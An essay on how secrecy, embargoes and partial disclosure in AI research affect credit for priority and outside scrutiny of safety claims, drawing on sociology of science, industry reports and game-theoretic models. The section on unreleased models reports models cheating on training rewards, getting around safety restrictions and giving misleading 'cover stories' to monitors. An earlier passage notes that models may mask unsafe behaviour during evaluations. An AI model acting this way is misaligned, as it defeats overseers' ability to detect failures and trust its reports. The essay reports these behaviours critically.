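# Delayed publication and secrecy in AI research: credit for priority and the scrutiny of safety-relevant ideas

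## What publication does for credit and for scrutiny

The makers of AI systems may hold back some or all of what they have learned. A company may finish a paper and keep it for months, announce a result without the method behind it, or report test scores from a model that nobody outside can run. Such withholding interferes with both credit and scrutiny in science. Publication puts a name and a date on a claim, which helps settle who gets the credit, and exposes the claim to people outside the work who may find it wrong.

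Priority is recognition as the first to make a discovery or state an idea. Scrutiny is checking by people who did not produce the work, through review, replication, criticism or use. Open publication means releasing a result promptly, with enough detail for others to check it and build on it, and it serves both priority and scrutiny. When work is kept secret, a company can get credit for a result that nobody else has been able to test.

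### Norms and the priority rule

*The Normative Structure of Science*, by the sociologist Robert Merton (1942), gives the classic account of why scientists publish. It describes four norms to which scientists hold one another. Universalism requires them to judge a claim by impersonal criteria, regardless of who makes it. Disinterestedness restrains self-serving claims, and Merton thought it worked mainly because colleagues would check those claims. Under "communism", which later writers often call communalism, findings belong to the whole community and scientists have a duty to communicate them. Under organised scepticism, scientists should suspend judgement on a belief until they have examined it using evidence and logic.

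Because scientific discoveries are owned in common, recognition is the only property a discoverer keeps. Boyle's name stays on Boyle's law, but neither he nor his heirs gained any special right to use it. Merton used this limit to explain why scientists fight so hard over recognition, as Newton and Leibniz did over the calculus. Recognition depends on publication, and Merton called secrecy the antithesis of the sharing norm. His example was Henry Cavendish, the English natural philosopher who left important discoveries unpublished. Other scientists admired Cavendish's talent but still thought he had done something wrong.

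Merton also believed that fraud was nearly absent from science, and he credited this to experts policing one another. He gave no count, and the belief now looks too optimistic. The mechanism is still sound, but it works only when other experts can see the findings. He warned that when they cannot check, the public has no way to tell genuine claims to scientific authority from spurious ones.

Commerce has a different rule. Merton quoted an American court decision of 1897 on the inventor's rights: "He may withhold the knowledge of it from the public." AI companies employ researchers who want scientific recognition, but they also own inventions that the law lets them keep secret.

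The priority rule, as Strevens (2003) defines it in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, rewards those who make a discovery first at the expense of everyone else working towards the same goal, no matter how close the others had come. Strevens, a philosopher of science, argues that this seemingly harsh rule benefits society by spreading researchers across competing projects. He thinks it suits cases in which a second success adds little to the first.

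A second success adds little only if the first one was right. Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, objects that the defence of the priority rule assumes findings will replicate, which evidence about the state of research gives reason to doubt. Romero adds that the rule discourages anyone from finding out, because a person who repeats an experiment earns almost no credit. So even where everything is public, credit does not fully reward scrutiny. The objection has more weight for claims about safety, since a second team that confirms or refutes the first may contribute as much as the discoverer did.

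In practice, the first to publish does not always get all the credit. The biologists Vale and Hyman (2016), in *Priority of discovery in the life sciences*, point out that several groups have often shared credit even though their papers came out at different times. Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, but the theory became known as Darwin's because of the mass of evidence in *On the Origin of Species*, as Wallace accepted.

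Vale and Hyman split the establishment of priority into two steps. Disclosure is the moment at which the discoverer hands the knowledge over, and it has a definite date. Validation is the slower process in which other scientists decide whether the work is correct and worth building on, and it can take years. An adequate disclosure, on their account, meets four conditions:

- it includes all the data, with a written interpretation
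- it describes the methods fully enough for others to replicate and extend the work
- it appears in a recognised and stable venue that will preserve it
- it carries a time stamp.

An announcement that establishes the date but omits the method fails the second condition. By this standard, the announcer has claimed the discovery without completing the disclosure on which priority depends. Vale and Hyman contrast this with the patent system, where people register inventions to exclude others or make them pay. Scientists publish so that others will use their work, and only that use can confirm that the discovery was real.

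### How AI research reaches the public

Most AI papers first appear as preprints. *Preprints* defines a preprint as a complete manuscript that its authors upload to a public server before peer review. arXiv, which the physicist Paul Ginsparg set up in 1991, has long been the usual server for computer science. Posting takes hours or days. *Ten simple rules to consider regarding preprint submission* stresses that the time stamp on the biology servers cannot be edited, so anyone can tell which of two rival papers appeared first. Many servers confirm that a manuscript is scientific, but nobody has to judge whether it is right before it is posted.

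Peer review comes next, and in AI it happens mostly at conferences. The main track of one of the largest, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), received 21,575 valid submissions in 2025 and accepted 5,290 (24.52%), according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). For the 2026 meeting, NeurIPS set the paper deadline for 6 May and the decision date for 24 September, 141 days later. Reviewers see an anonymous version, but the NeurIPS template allows authors to circulate a preprint under their own names if they do not say where they have submitted it. A preprint can therefore establish credit months before any reviewer has finished reading the paper.

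Conference deadlines limit how thorough such a review can be. In 2025, some authors complained that area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, had raised new objections the authors had no chance to answer. The NeurIPS chairs replied that a fair right of reply would add weeks and derail conference planning. Journals have more time, and some, including the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, take papers on a rolling schedule (NeurIPS, 2026). Even there, a referee usually reads the paper without rerunning the experiments. Vale and Hyman call peer review a first step towards validation and note that papers in prominent journals have turned out to be wrong and, in rare cases, falsified.

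Checking a paper's results thoroughly takes more than its text. Another team can repeat an experiment if it has the code and data. With the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour, outsiders can run the model themselves and test it on questions its makers never tried. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, observed that few researchers or laboratories always published systems that others could run, and that papers often lacked the models, data and source code needed for a straightforward replication. The reasons were often practical or commercial. Partial secrecy was therefore ordinary in AI before anyone defended it on safety grounds, though Whittlestone and Ovadya add that this does not justify more of it.

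Companies also publish outside the scientific channels. A system card is a developer's own report on a model's abilities, tests and risks, usually published when the model is released. A company blog post can range from a full technical report to a few paragraphs with a chart. No independent editor decides whether either should appear. The developer may invite outside testers before release, but it chooses them and sets the terms. After release, readers can look for inconsistencies and, if the model is on sale, repeat some of the tests. A blog post is also a weaker record of priority than a preprint, because the company can edit or delete it, while a preprint server keeps the dated original.

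### What a developer can keep secret

"Secret research" can mean four things. Suppose a laboratory finds that removing certain documents from a model's training data makes the model less likely to deceive its users.

The laboratory can hide that it is working on deception at all. Outsiders then cannot credit or check the work, and another team may spend a year on the same question. It can instead disclose the project but withhold the result. Outsiders then cannot tell whether the filtering worked, and a laboratory that reports only its successes will give them an overly optimistic picture.

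Perhaps more often, a developer announces the result but withholds the method. The laboratory reports that deception fell by half but does not say which documents it removed. It can expect some credit from the announcement, but no other team can repeat the work. A laboratory can also do the opposite, publishing which documents to remove but withholding the evidence, including the test questions, the model's answers and the failed runs. Other teams can then try the method, which may be a better check than reading the original data. But if each attempt requires an expensive training run, few will try, and the rest must trust the laboratory's measurements.

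People disagree about whether a method can be kept secret and still be seriously checked. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, believes it can, and compares AI developers with drug companies, which publish trial protocols and data on adverse events while keeping their synthesis routes confidential. But the comparison depends on a regulator with the power to inspect the confidential file, which AI may lack.

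Secrecy also varies by audience and by duration. Whittlestone and Ovadya divide any release into its content, timing and distribution. Navaie arranges similar choices in a graded series. A developer may publish everything, remove some passages or components, share sensitive material only with vetted outsiders, or postpone the release. A developer might redact a paper if one passage would help an attacker, or postpone it if someone can fix the flaw it describes in the meantime.

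An embargo keeps finished work unpublished for a fixed period. Errors in the work go unchallenged during that time, but the evidence eventually comes out, and a reliable dated record can support the laboratory's claim to have been first. If a laboratory never publishes, others can learn whether its findings are true only by reaching the same results independently, and the laboratory has little besides its word to show that it was first.

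From outside, it may be hard to tell which of these is happening, because a delay with no stated end looks the same as a refusal to publish. Navaie proposes that the developer announce immediately that it is holding something back and why, and give a date or condition for reconsidering. Outsiders could then at least notice when a temporary restriction had become permanent.

### Safety-relevant ideas

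An idea is safety-relevant when people will rely on it to keep an AI system from doing harm. It can be a training method meant to make a model safer, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training shifts the model towards the answers they prefer. It can also be the discovery that such a method fails, say because the trained model still gives dangerous instructions once a user rewords the request. An argument that a model is safe to use also counts. A structured version of this argument, which engineers call a safety case, is a chain of claims, each with its evidence, which concludes that the risk in a particular setting is acceptable.

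By contrast, customers scrutinize an ordinary performance claim, such as a high score on a mathematics test, by using the model. If the score is inflated, they soon find out because the model gets their sums wrong. They lose time and money, and they switch to something else.

A safety claim is about what a model will not do, and ordinary use is a poor check on that. Navaie describes the task as supplying evidence of absence for failures that may be both rare and severe. If a model does something dangerous an average of once per 1,000 requests of a certain kind, a tester who tries 1,000 independent requests has a 37% chance of seeing no failure (0.999^1,000). It takes about 3,000 trials without a failure to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, and a model with that rate would still fail about 1,000 times in a million such requests. These figures assume that the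 tests resemble real use, but attackers will look for requests that do not resemble the tests. Navaie adds that an advanced model may mask unsafe behaviour during an evaluation, which would make a clean record even weaker evidence. Outsiders who bring different tests are therefore more useful for checking a safety claim than for checking a mathematics score.

If a training method meant to be safer has a hidden error, a team that trusts it may drop other safeguards and reuse the method on each new model, spreading the mistake to many systems. The error may go unnoticed until the conditions that trigger the failure arise.

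If a laboratory mistakenly reports that a method fails and nobody can examine the report, engineers may abandon a sound method or repair the wrong part of it. If the report is correct but stays private, every other developer who uses the method keeps relying on something that one laboratory already knows is broken. Keeping a speed improvement secret does no comparable harm, because rivals who never hear of it only run slower.

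An error in the argument that a model is safe to use can lead to harm most directly, because a release may follow from that argument. The people exposed to the model did not write the argument and may never see it. Navaie proposes requiring stronger evidence the more directly an error could lead to harm. A claim that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failure would need adversarial testing or an independent replication. A claim used to justify deployment would have to meet all eight principles of his code, unless the developer documented an exception for dangerous information. These are one researcher's proposals and are not binding.

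It is uncertain how much outside testing current work on AI alignment, the problem of making a system's goals and behaviour acceptable to people, receives. In a pilot study, Navaie coded ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations in some substance, by a standard he himself describes as low. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external adversarial test of its central claim. The sample was very small and had a single coder, and the 95% interval for the true share of papers citing such a test runs from zero to 27.8%. The measure is also strict, since a new paper can hardly cite a replication of a result it is the first to report. Replications may have followed later, but the papers cited no outside test that their first readers could consult.

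## What AI developers now publish, delay and withhold

In 2017 researchers at Google published the design of the transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models. Anyone could build on the paper, as OpenAI did with its GPT models. Google had patented part of the design, but the rest of the industry used it for free, as Grasso (2026) notes in *Valgono miliardi, ma non pubblicano ricerche*.

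Large AI laboratories published much of their research openly in the 2010s. OpenAI made an exception in 2019, when it held back the full GPT-2 language model for several months because it feared misuse, though it described how the model worked.

OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 was a sharper break from earlier practice. It gave the model's scores on many exams but left out the architecture, size, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI cited both competition and safety, without saying which reason applied to which omission. Competition explains some of the omissions more easily than safety does. Rivals would have liked to know GPT-4's size, but knowing it would hardly have helped anyone commit a crime. Withholding it is a safety measure only if faster progress by rivals is itself dangerous.

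One way to find out what a developer has withheld is to list everything another team would need to repeat the work, then cross off what the developer has released. For a language model, the list would include the architecture, training data, code, amount of computing and weights, along with the questions and scoring rules for each test. After publishing the GPT-4 report, OpenAI had still not released most of these items.

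### The embargo at Google DeepMind

Such a list helps only when the developer has announced something. If managers block a paper internally, outsiders can't tell that anything is missing unless someone tells them, usually a member of staff.

On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some papers about generative AI that it considered strategically sensitive, according to Fortune's (2026) summary of the report. Researchers now needed several approvals before they could publish, according to Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research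 publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind refused to release some work containing sensitive information about Gemini, its family of AI models.

The scientists also said DeepMind had held back work in which Google's own models performed worse and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Google told the Financial Times that its changes preserved its teams' ability to publish, and a person close to DeepMind denied that it blocked papers on security flaws.

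The accounts of seven people who chose to speak to a newspaper are better evidence that DeepMind's publication rules existed than of how many papers it delayed or stopped, which they cannot show. Google's reply accepted that it was changing its policies. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* repeats what one current researcher told the newspaper: "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now."

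The embargo delays scrutiny by half a year. Withholding unflattering results does more lasting damage because it distorts what readers conclude from the published papers. Suppose a laboratory runs 20 comparisons with rival models and loses eight. If it publishes only the 12 wins, each paper may be accurate and pass careful review, but readers will still think the laboratory's models always win.

DeepMind may also have left ChatGPT's users exposed by holding back information about a weakness in OpenAI's models, unless it told OpenAI privately so the company could fix it.

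DeepMind may also have lost staff because of the rules. In August 2026 Fortune covered a report on AI talent by the research firm Zeki, whose researchers said the laboratory's losses had coincided with the tighter publication rules. Of those who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The timing suggests a link, but Anthropic and OpenAI keep their methods secret too, so people who joined them were probably not leaving mainly to publish. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* reports that companies across the industry are withholding research they might once have shared, so ideas move more slowly between them.

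### Companies with few or no papers

Many AI companies publish few or no papers to begin with. In July 2026, John Ioannidis, who studies the reliability of research at Stanford University, and two colleagues posted a preprint called *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*. A unicorn is a private company worth at least $1 billion, and they examined all 317 in AI from 1998 to 2025. They counted a paper or preprint only if a company researcher was its first or last author, which usually indicates a leading role in the work. Grasso reports that they found 2,077 such publications, of which 1,389 were peer-reviewed and 688 were preprints.

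Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers* reports that 166 of 317 AI unicorns (52.4%) had published no research papers. Sixteen companies produced 59.9% of the papers and received 92% of the citations. OpenAI alone had 39.4% of the citations, and the Chinese facial-recognition company Megvii had 26.6%. Only 24 companies had ever published a paper cited more than 200 times. In 2025 the whole group led about 950 of the 919,486 AI papers published worldwide, or roughly one in a thousand.

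Ioannidis had earlier criticised the blood-testing company Theranos for what he called "stealth research". Theranos reached a valuation of $9 billion without a peer-reviewed paper to validate its technology, and it turned out to be a fraud. The AI study gives some reason to think investors still do not insist on publication. The correlation between a company's valuation and its number of papers was 0.017, which is indistinguishable from zero, though this is a crude measure when half of the companies have no papers at all.

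The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and its count does not distinguish companies that withhold research from companies that do none. A company that sells software built on someone else's model may have no discovery to report. The team acknowledges that it would also have missed research that companies circulated only internally and papers whose authors did not disclose their employer. The sample excludes Google and Meta because they are not startups, so the study does not show whether DeepMind's embargo reduced its output.

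Blog posts and technical reports are a larger gap in a count of papers. Grasso writes that companies announce models in posts and release the code or data outside academic channels, a trend that people at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, call the "blogification" of research. Some of these releases are easier to check than a conventional paper. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI, for example, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model on Hugging Face, so outsiders can run it. Chinese companies in the study also published more consistently than American ones. Other companies' posts come with no code or weights, and a count of papers does not distinguish them from the releases that outsiders can check.

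### What companies disclose about their models

A better measure is what the documents contain. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about a leading model. Its indicators cover the resources that went into the model, such as data and computing, as well as its abilities, its risks and what happens once people use it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 40.69 across 13 companies, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023.

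| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. IBM's result weakens the argument that a company cannot disclose more and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other companies, which may ask for such information before they buy, and it is not competing to build the most capable model.

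Part of the fall since 2024 may come from how the index was compiled. Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the indicators for 2025 and scored several companies for the first time. They also found that companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so a low score can reflect unwillingness to prepare one. But some companies did disclose less than before. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points, Mistral's by 37 and OpenAI's by 14.

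Companies were most secretive about training data, training compute, and how people use their models and what effects this has. Competition explains some of this, since a good data recipe is valuable. Another likely reason is the risk of lawsuits, because a company that lists its sources also tells copyright holders what it copied. Anthropic had recently agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit.

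Test results were easier to find. Companies published many evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks, but often without enough detail for anyone to reproduce them. Only some companies let outside evaluators assess a model before its release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. A model trained on the test questions may simply repeat memorised answers. If the questions came from a safety test, the model might refuse the dangerous requests it had seen in training and comply with others.

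Developers can release a model's weights and still withhold other information. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all released weights but averaged only 30 on the index. Outsiders can run those models and look for failures, which is a serious form of scrutiny, but they cannot tell what data the models were trained on or how much of a test score comes from memorization.

### Models that stay inside the company

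Much of that scrutiny depends on outsiders having a model to test, and by late 2026 the most capable models were often unavailable to them. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by the news site Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than any they had made public. She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who told her that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some people in those debates wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

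The sources described two technical problems. The first is cheating during reinforcement learning, a part of training in which a model tries things out and receives a reward when it passes a test. As models become more capable, they get better at earning the reward by cheating, sometimes by getting around a safety restriction. The second is that this cheating is becoming harder to detect. Researchers have tried to catch it by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but the newest internal models write out less of their reasoning, and some produce a misleading "cover story" for whoever is monitoring them.

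Outsiders know of these important safety findings only second-hand, and they cannot measure how often the cover stories occur or test a remedy on the models concerned. The companies have announced mathematical results obtained with unreleased models. Such models can also do harm outside the company, and Mills notes that unreleased models carried out the 2026 attack on Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed part of one model's training to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

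Neither company had announced a general halt. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) notes that OpenAI released two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November, a week before Mills's report. Mills's report is therefore good evidence of a serious dispute inside the companies, but it does not show that they have decided to withhold their best models.

Companies increasingly give selected customers access to a model instead of releasing it fully or keeping it internal. When Google announced Gemini 4 Argon in the autumn of 2026, only chosen cybersecurity workers could use it at first. According to Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026), Google had published Argon's results itself and few others could verify them. Anthropic likewise limited its Claude Mythos Preview to a small number of organisations. In June,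 it also suspended access to two other models for almost three weeks to comply with American export controls.

Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, published in July 2026, set out a commercial case for keeping a model in-house. A company far ahead of its rivals can sell access to its best model at a high price. If several companies are level, access becomes cheap and the profit moves to products built on the models. A company with a narrow lead might therefore do best to keep its strongest model and use it to build products that competitors cannot match. The lost income from selling access is a strong reason against this plan. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, disavowed it that week, saying, "I want to put that in everyone's hands."

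Mills's sources worried that executives would release unsafe models for profit. The profit motive can lead a company to release a model or to withhold it, so that motive alone does not explain why a company has withheld a particular model.

### OpenAI publishes its pretraining figures

In the same week as Mills's report, OpenAI disclosed something that developers normally guard. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a series of internal measurements in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. They concern pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. The measure is log-perplexity. For a test text of N tokens, it is

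L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

where each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that predicted every token with certainty would score zero, so lower is better.

GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A recent model scored about 0.76, and Pachocki writes that OpenAI's models began solving important open problems in mathematics at that level. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token (the geometric mean) rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the recent model. Pachocki argues that small gains on this measure have repeatedly brought abilities nobody had predicted, and he expects more of them between 0.70 and 0.68. He wants developers to agree on a limit they will not cross until they can monitor their models better, which requires a number that companies are willing to reveal.

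Pachocki acknowledges that the pretraining figures OpenAI disclosed give competitors a clearer view of its position, but says the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighs this. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that no comparable figures are available from other laboratories. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that several people outside OpenAI welcomed the disclosure, including staff of METR, an organisation that tests AI models.

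This is still only a partial disclosure, because OpenAI published the scores without the methods that produced them, and the test text is its own internal code. Test text has to stay out of the training data, or the score would partly measure memorization. Keeping the code private helps with that, but the code is also commercially valuable, and nobody else can repeat the measurement without it.

This makes it hard to resolve doubts about the figures. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. With longer tokens, a model makes fewer but harder predictions, so scores per token are not directly comparable unless OpenAI corrected for the change. Mowshowitz reports a concern that it may not have. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspected that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz thinks possible but unlikely.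 Both tokenizers are public, so an outsider with the test text could count the tokens each produces and work out how far the switch alone would shift a score.

Comparing companies would be even harder because each developer uses its own test text and training data, as Microsoft's AI chief objected in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki concedes this, and also that perplexity misses improvements made after pretraining, such as training a model to reason step by step. A shared test might make companies' scores comparable, but someone would have to keep it secret, because a public test would soon end up in the training data.

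### Working out the motive

The easiest way to judge a company's stated reason for withholding research is to compare it with exactly what was withheld. If the reason is misuse, the missing part should be something an attacker could use, and the company should be willing to show it to people who defend against attacks. If it won't, or if it also leaves out harmless details that a rival would want, competition is the more likely explanation. A developer that applies its rule unevenly, calling its own failures too dangerous to publish but readily publishing a rival's, is probably protecting its reputation.

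These signs can mislead because one restriction often has several purposes. Xataka mentions that OpenAI broke up a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning and attributed the campaign partly to people linked to Moonshot AI. Hiding the reasoning protects OpenAI from a competitor, though it may also serve other purposes. Outsiders can seldom prove a motive, but they can ask for the evidence listed in the last column of the table below.

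| Motive | What it usually hides | What an outsider can look for |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Architecture, data recipes, training methods, amount of computing, the strongest models | The missing detail would help a rival more than an attacker. The company uses it in a product, or publishes once rivals have caught up. |
| Misuse | Working attacks, instructions for causing harm, weights of dangerous models | The company names the harm, removes only the parts that would enable it, and shows those parts to vetted defenders. |
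| Reputation | Failed experiments, lost comparisons, accidents | Nearly all published results are favourable. A test the company used to report disappears, or outsiders get worse results on the released model. |
| Law | Sources of training data, personal data, material under export control | The silence follows a lawsuit or an order, and other companies under the same rule behave alike. Court records may fill the gap. |
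| Keeping test material out of training data | Test questions, answers, held-out text | The company describes the test and publishes sample questions. It lets an independent body run the test, and releases old questions after replacing them. |

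## What a delay costs in credit

A laboratory that holds back a finished result risks someone else publishing it first. The credit it can expect to lose depends on how likely that is and how much credit the second team to publish still receives. Two economists have measured how much the second team receives in one branch of biology. Estimating the likelihood requires an assumption about how fast rivals work.

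Credit also affects whether researchers want to delay. Publishing a partial result earns recognition now, while hiding it preserves a lead over competitors. Philosophers of science disagree about which incentive matters more.

### When it pays to share part of a discovery

Heesen (2017) argues in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* that scientists who care only about credit will often share their results anyway. "Communism" here is Merton's norm of common ownership. Heesen models research as a race through several stages, each of which yields a publishable result worth a fixed amount of credit. Under the priority rule, the credit for each stage goes to whoever publishes it first. A scientist who finishes a stage can publish at once, which earns the credit but lets everyone else start the next stage too. She can also keep the result secret and start the next stage alone, but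 a rival may then publish it before she does. Whoever completes the last stage always publishes.

The time each stage takes is random. The chance that scientist i needs longer than t to finish stage j is e^(−λᵢⱼt), where λᵢⱼ is her speed at that stage.

Suppose two equally fast scientists face two equally hard stages worth 16 points each, and one of them has just finished the first. If she publishes, she gets 16 points and an even chance of the other 16, for an average of 24. If she hides the result, she has an even chance of finishing the second stage before her rival finishes the first and collecting all 32 points. Otherwise the rival catches up, publishes the first stage and races her for the second, which leaves her with 8 points on average. Hiding is therefore worth ½ × 32 + ½ × 8 = 20 points, so she should publish.

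In one of Heesen's examples, the second stage is three times as quick as the first. Publishing is still worth 24 points, but the scientist who is ahead now has a three-in-four chance of finishing before her rival catches up, so hiding is worth ¾ × 32 + ¼ × 8 = 26. Both scientists therefore do best to hide their results, whatever the other does. If both hide, each can expect 16 points at the start of the race, the same as if both had shared.

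Heesen's condition for sharing, which he calls Proportional Credit, rules such cases out. For every scientist i, and every stage j that comes before a stage j′, it requires

cⱼλᵢⱼ ≥ cⱼ′λᵢⱼ′,

where c is the credit for a stage. In other words, later stages must not pay better for their difficulty than earlier ones. When this holds, Heesen proves that immediate publication by everyone is the only equilibrium, meaning the only arrangement in which nobody could do better by changing strategy alone. The scientists don't have to be good at game theory either. If each occasionally tries a different strategy and keeps whichever earned more credit, they will very probably all end up sharing.

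He accepts that the condition can fail, because the person who completes the final step may get an outsized share of the credit. The physicists Schawlow and Townes published the theory of the laser and then lost the race to build a working one, at least partly because their paper had spurred other teams.

Strevens, whose defence of the priority rule Romero criticised, thinks the rule gives scientists a strong reason to keep their progress secret until they have made the discovery. In *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract* (2017), he asks whether competing research programmes would nevertheless agree to share. His model separates a programme's chance of succeeding at all from its chance of finishing first when its rival would also succeed. Sharing raises every programme's chance of success. If it also speeds them all up in the same proportion, it does not change which is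 likely to finish first when both would succeed.

Suppose two laboratories each have an independent 50% chance of success and are equally likely to finish first if both would succeed. Each has a 37.5% chance of winning the credit, and there is a 25% chance that nobody makes the discovery. If sharing raises both laboratories' chances of success to 70%, each wins the credit 45.5% of the time, and the chance that nobody makes the discovery drops to 9%. But if only one laboratory shares, only its rival's chance of success rises to 70%, and the one that shared wins at most 32.5% of the time. Both are better off under an agreement to share, but each would be tempted to break it. Strevens concludes that scientists should be willing to sign a social contract that enforces sharing.

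Heesen thinks the contract is often unnecessary because scientists can claim credit for partial results. This argument applies only to results big enough to publish. Strevens also wants scientists to share raw data and the details of their methods, and Heesen concedes that they share these much less because they get little credit for doing so.

### A company that earns revenue

Heesen's condition doesn't fit an AI company well, because the company earns most of its money once it has a product to sell. Suppose again that two companies are equally fast and the two stages are equally hard. Publishing the first stage is worth 10, in reputation and easier hiring, and launching the product first is worth 100. A company that has finished the first stage can expect 10 + ½ × 100 = 60 if it publishes and ½ × 110 + ½ × 50 = 80 if it keeps quiet. With these assumptions, secrecy is the better choice whenever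 the product is worth more than twice as much as the paper.

Heesen's scientists always publish the last stage, but a company can sell access to a model for years without explaining how it built it. The race between companies is also less desperate than a race for a discovery, because a product that comes second still sells, but this gives a company no new reason to publish.

Strevens's contract is also harder to apply to companies. A market leader that shares everything probably helps its followers more than they help it, so sharing would change who is likely to win. Two scientists are both better off if sharing gives each a better chance of a discovery, but two companies that reach the same ability may compete away the profit from it.

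Safety research is a more promising case for a contract. If a method stops models from deceiving users, every developer could adopt it with little effect on who sells the most, and each would be safer from the others' accidents. But it is hard to decide what counts as safety research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made language models safer, but it also made them much easier to sell, so a company that had invented it might reasonably have called it a trade secret.

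*To be scientific is to be communist* argues that commercial research differs from academic research and is often a worse way to gain knowledge. AI companies blur this distinction, because an individual researcher may be playing something like Heesen's game while the employer, who decides what to publish, is playing a different one.

### How early academics share

*Study of prepublication disclosure shows some do and some don't* (Yirka, 2018) describes a survey of 7,103 faculty researchers in nine fields in the United States, Germany and Switzerland, by a team that included researchers at Georgia Tech. About 67% had disclosed details of their work before publication, most often to get feedback, but also to get credit and attract collaborators. In fields with more formulaic problems, some disclosed early to deter others from working on the same problem. Neither Heesen's nor Strevens's model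 includes this use of openness.

Computer scientists, engineers and researchers in medical schools were among the less willing to share. Differences in researchers' beliefs about norms, competition and commercial prospects accounted for about 70% of the variation between fields. However, the survey counts people who disclosed something, including some who withheld crucial results when they spoke in public.

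University researchers also face commercial pressure. In *“Open science” meets commercial realities*, a study of synthetic biology in Australia, one scientist recalled that the commercialization office wanted the group to "say nothing" until a certain point in the patenting process, even though the scientist still needed to publish and present the work.

### What the runner-up keeps

The best measurements of scooping come from structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional structures of proteins. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of these structures. Journals require scientists to deposit a structure there before publication. The archive keeps it confidential until the paper appears, usually two to six months later, or for a year at most. This let Hill and Stein find pairs of teams that had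 each finished the same protein without seeing the other's result, including teams that never published.

They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017. Compared with the winners, the teams that came second

- were 2.6 percentage points less likely to publish at all, where 88% of winners did
- were about 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal
- received 21% fewer citations over five years.

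The runner-up thus got about 44% of the pair's combined citations, far more than the zero it would get under a strict priority rule. Most of the citation loss came from being published in a less prominent journal. When Hill and Stein compared papers within the same journal, the gap shrank to 4%.

Winners came somewhat more often from North America and from top-ranked universities, so chance does not entirely decide these races, but adjusting for such differences barely changed Hill and Stein's estimates. Timing mattered more. Papers released within a month of each other showed no difference in citations, while a runner-up released eight months later received about half as many as the winner. Some of that gap may exist because slower teams differ in other ways, but it suggests that a long embargo reduces citations by more than the 21% average.

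Scientists expect being scooped to be far worse than it is. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to imagine they had just finished a very promising project. On average, they put the chance of being scooped before publication at 27%. The actual rate in the archive was about 3%, or 8% among projects more like the imagined one. Respondents who then imagined losing to a paper in *Science* expected 59% fewer citations than the winner. Hill told Kellogg Insight, for *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science*, that scientists "think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not."

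Biologists who post preprints seldom report losing priority or their preferred journal as a result, though others fear this. *Technical and social issues influencing the adoption of preprints* cites a survey by the preprint server bioRxiv in which about 2% of respondents said it had happened to them. These are self-reports, but they give little support to the idea that secrecy prevents scooping.

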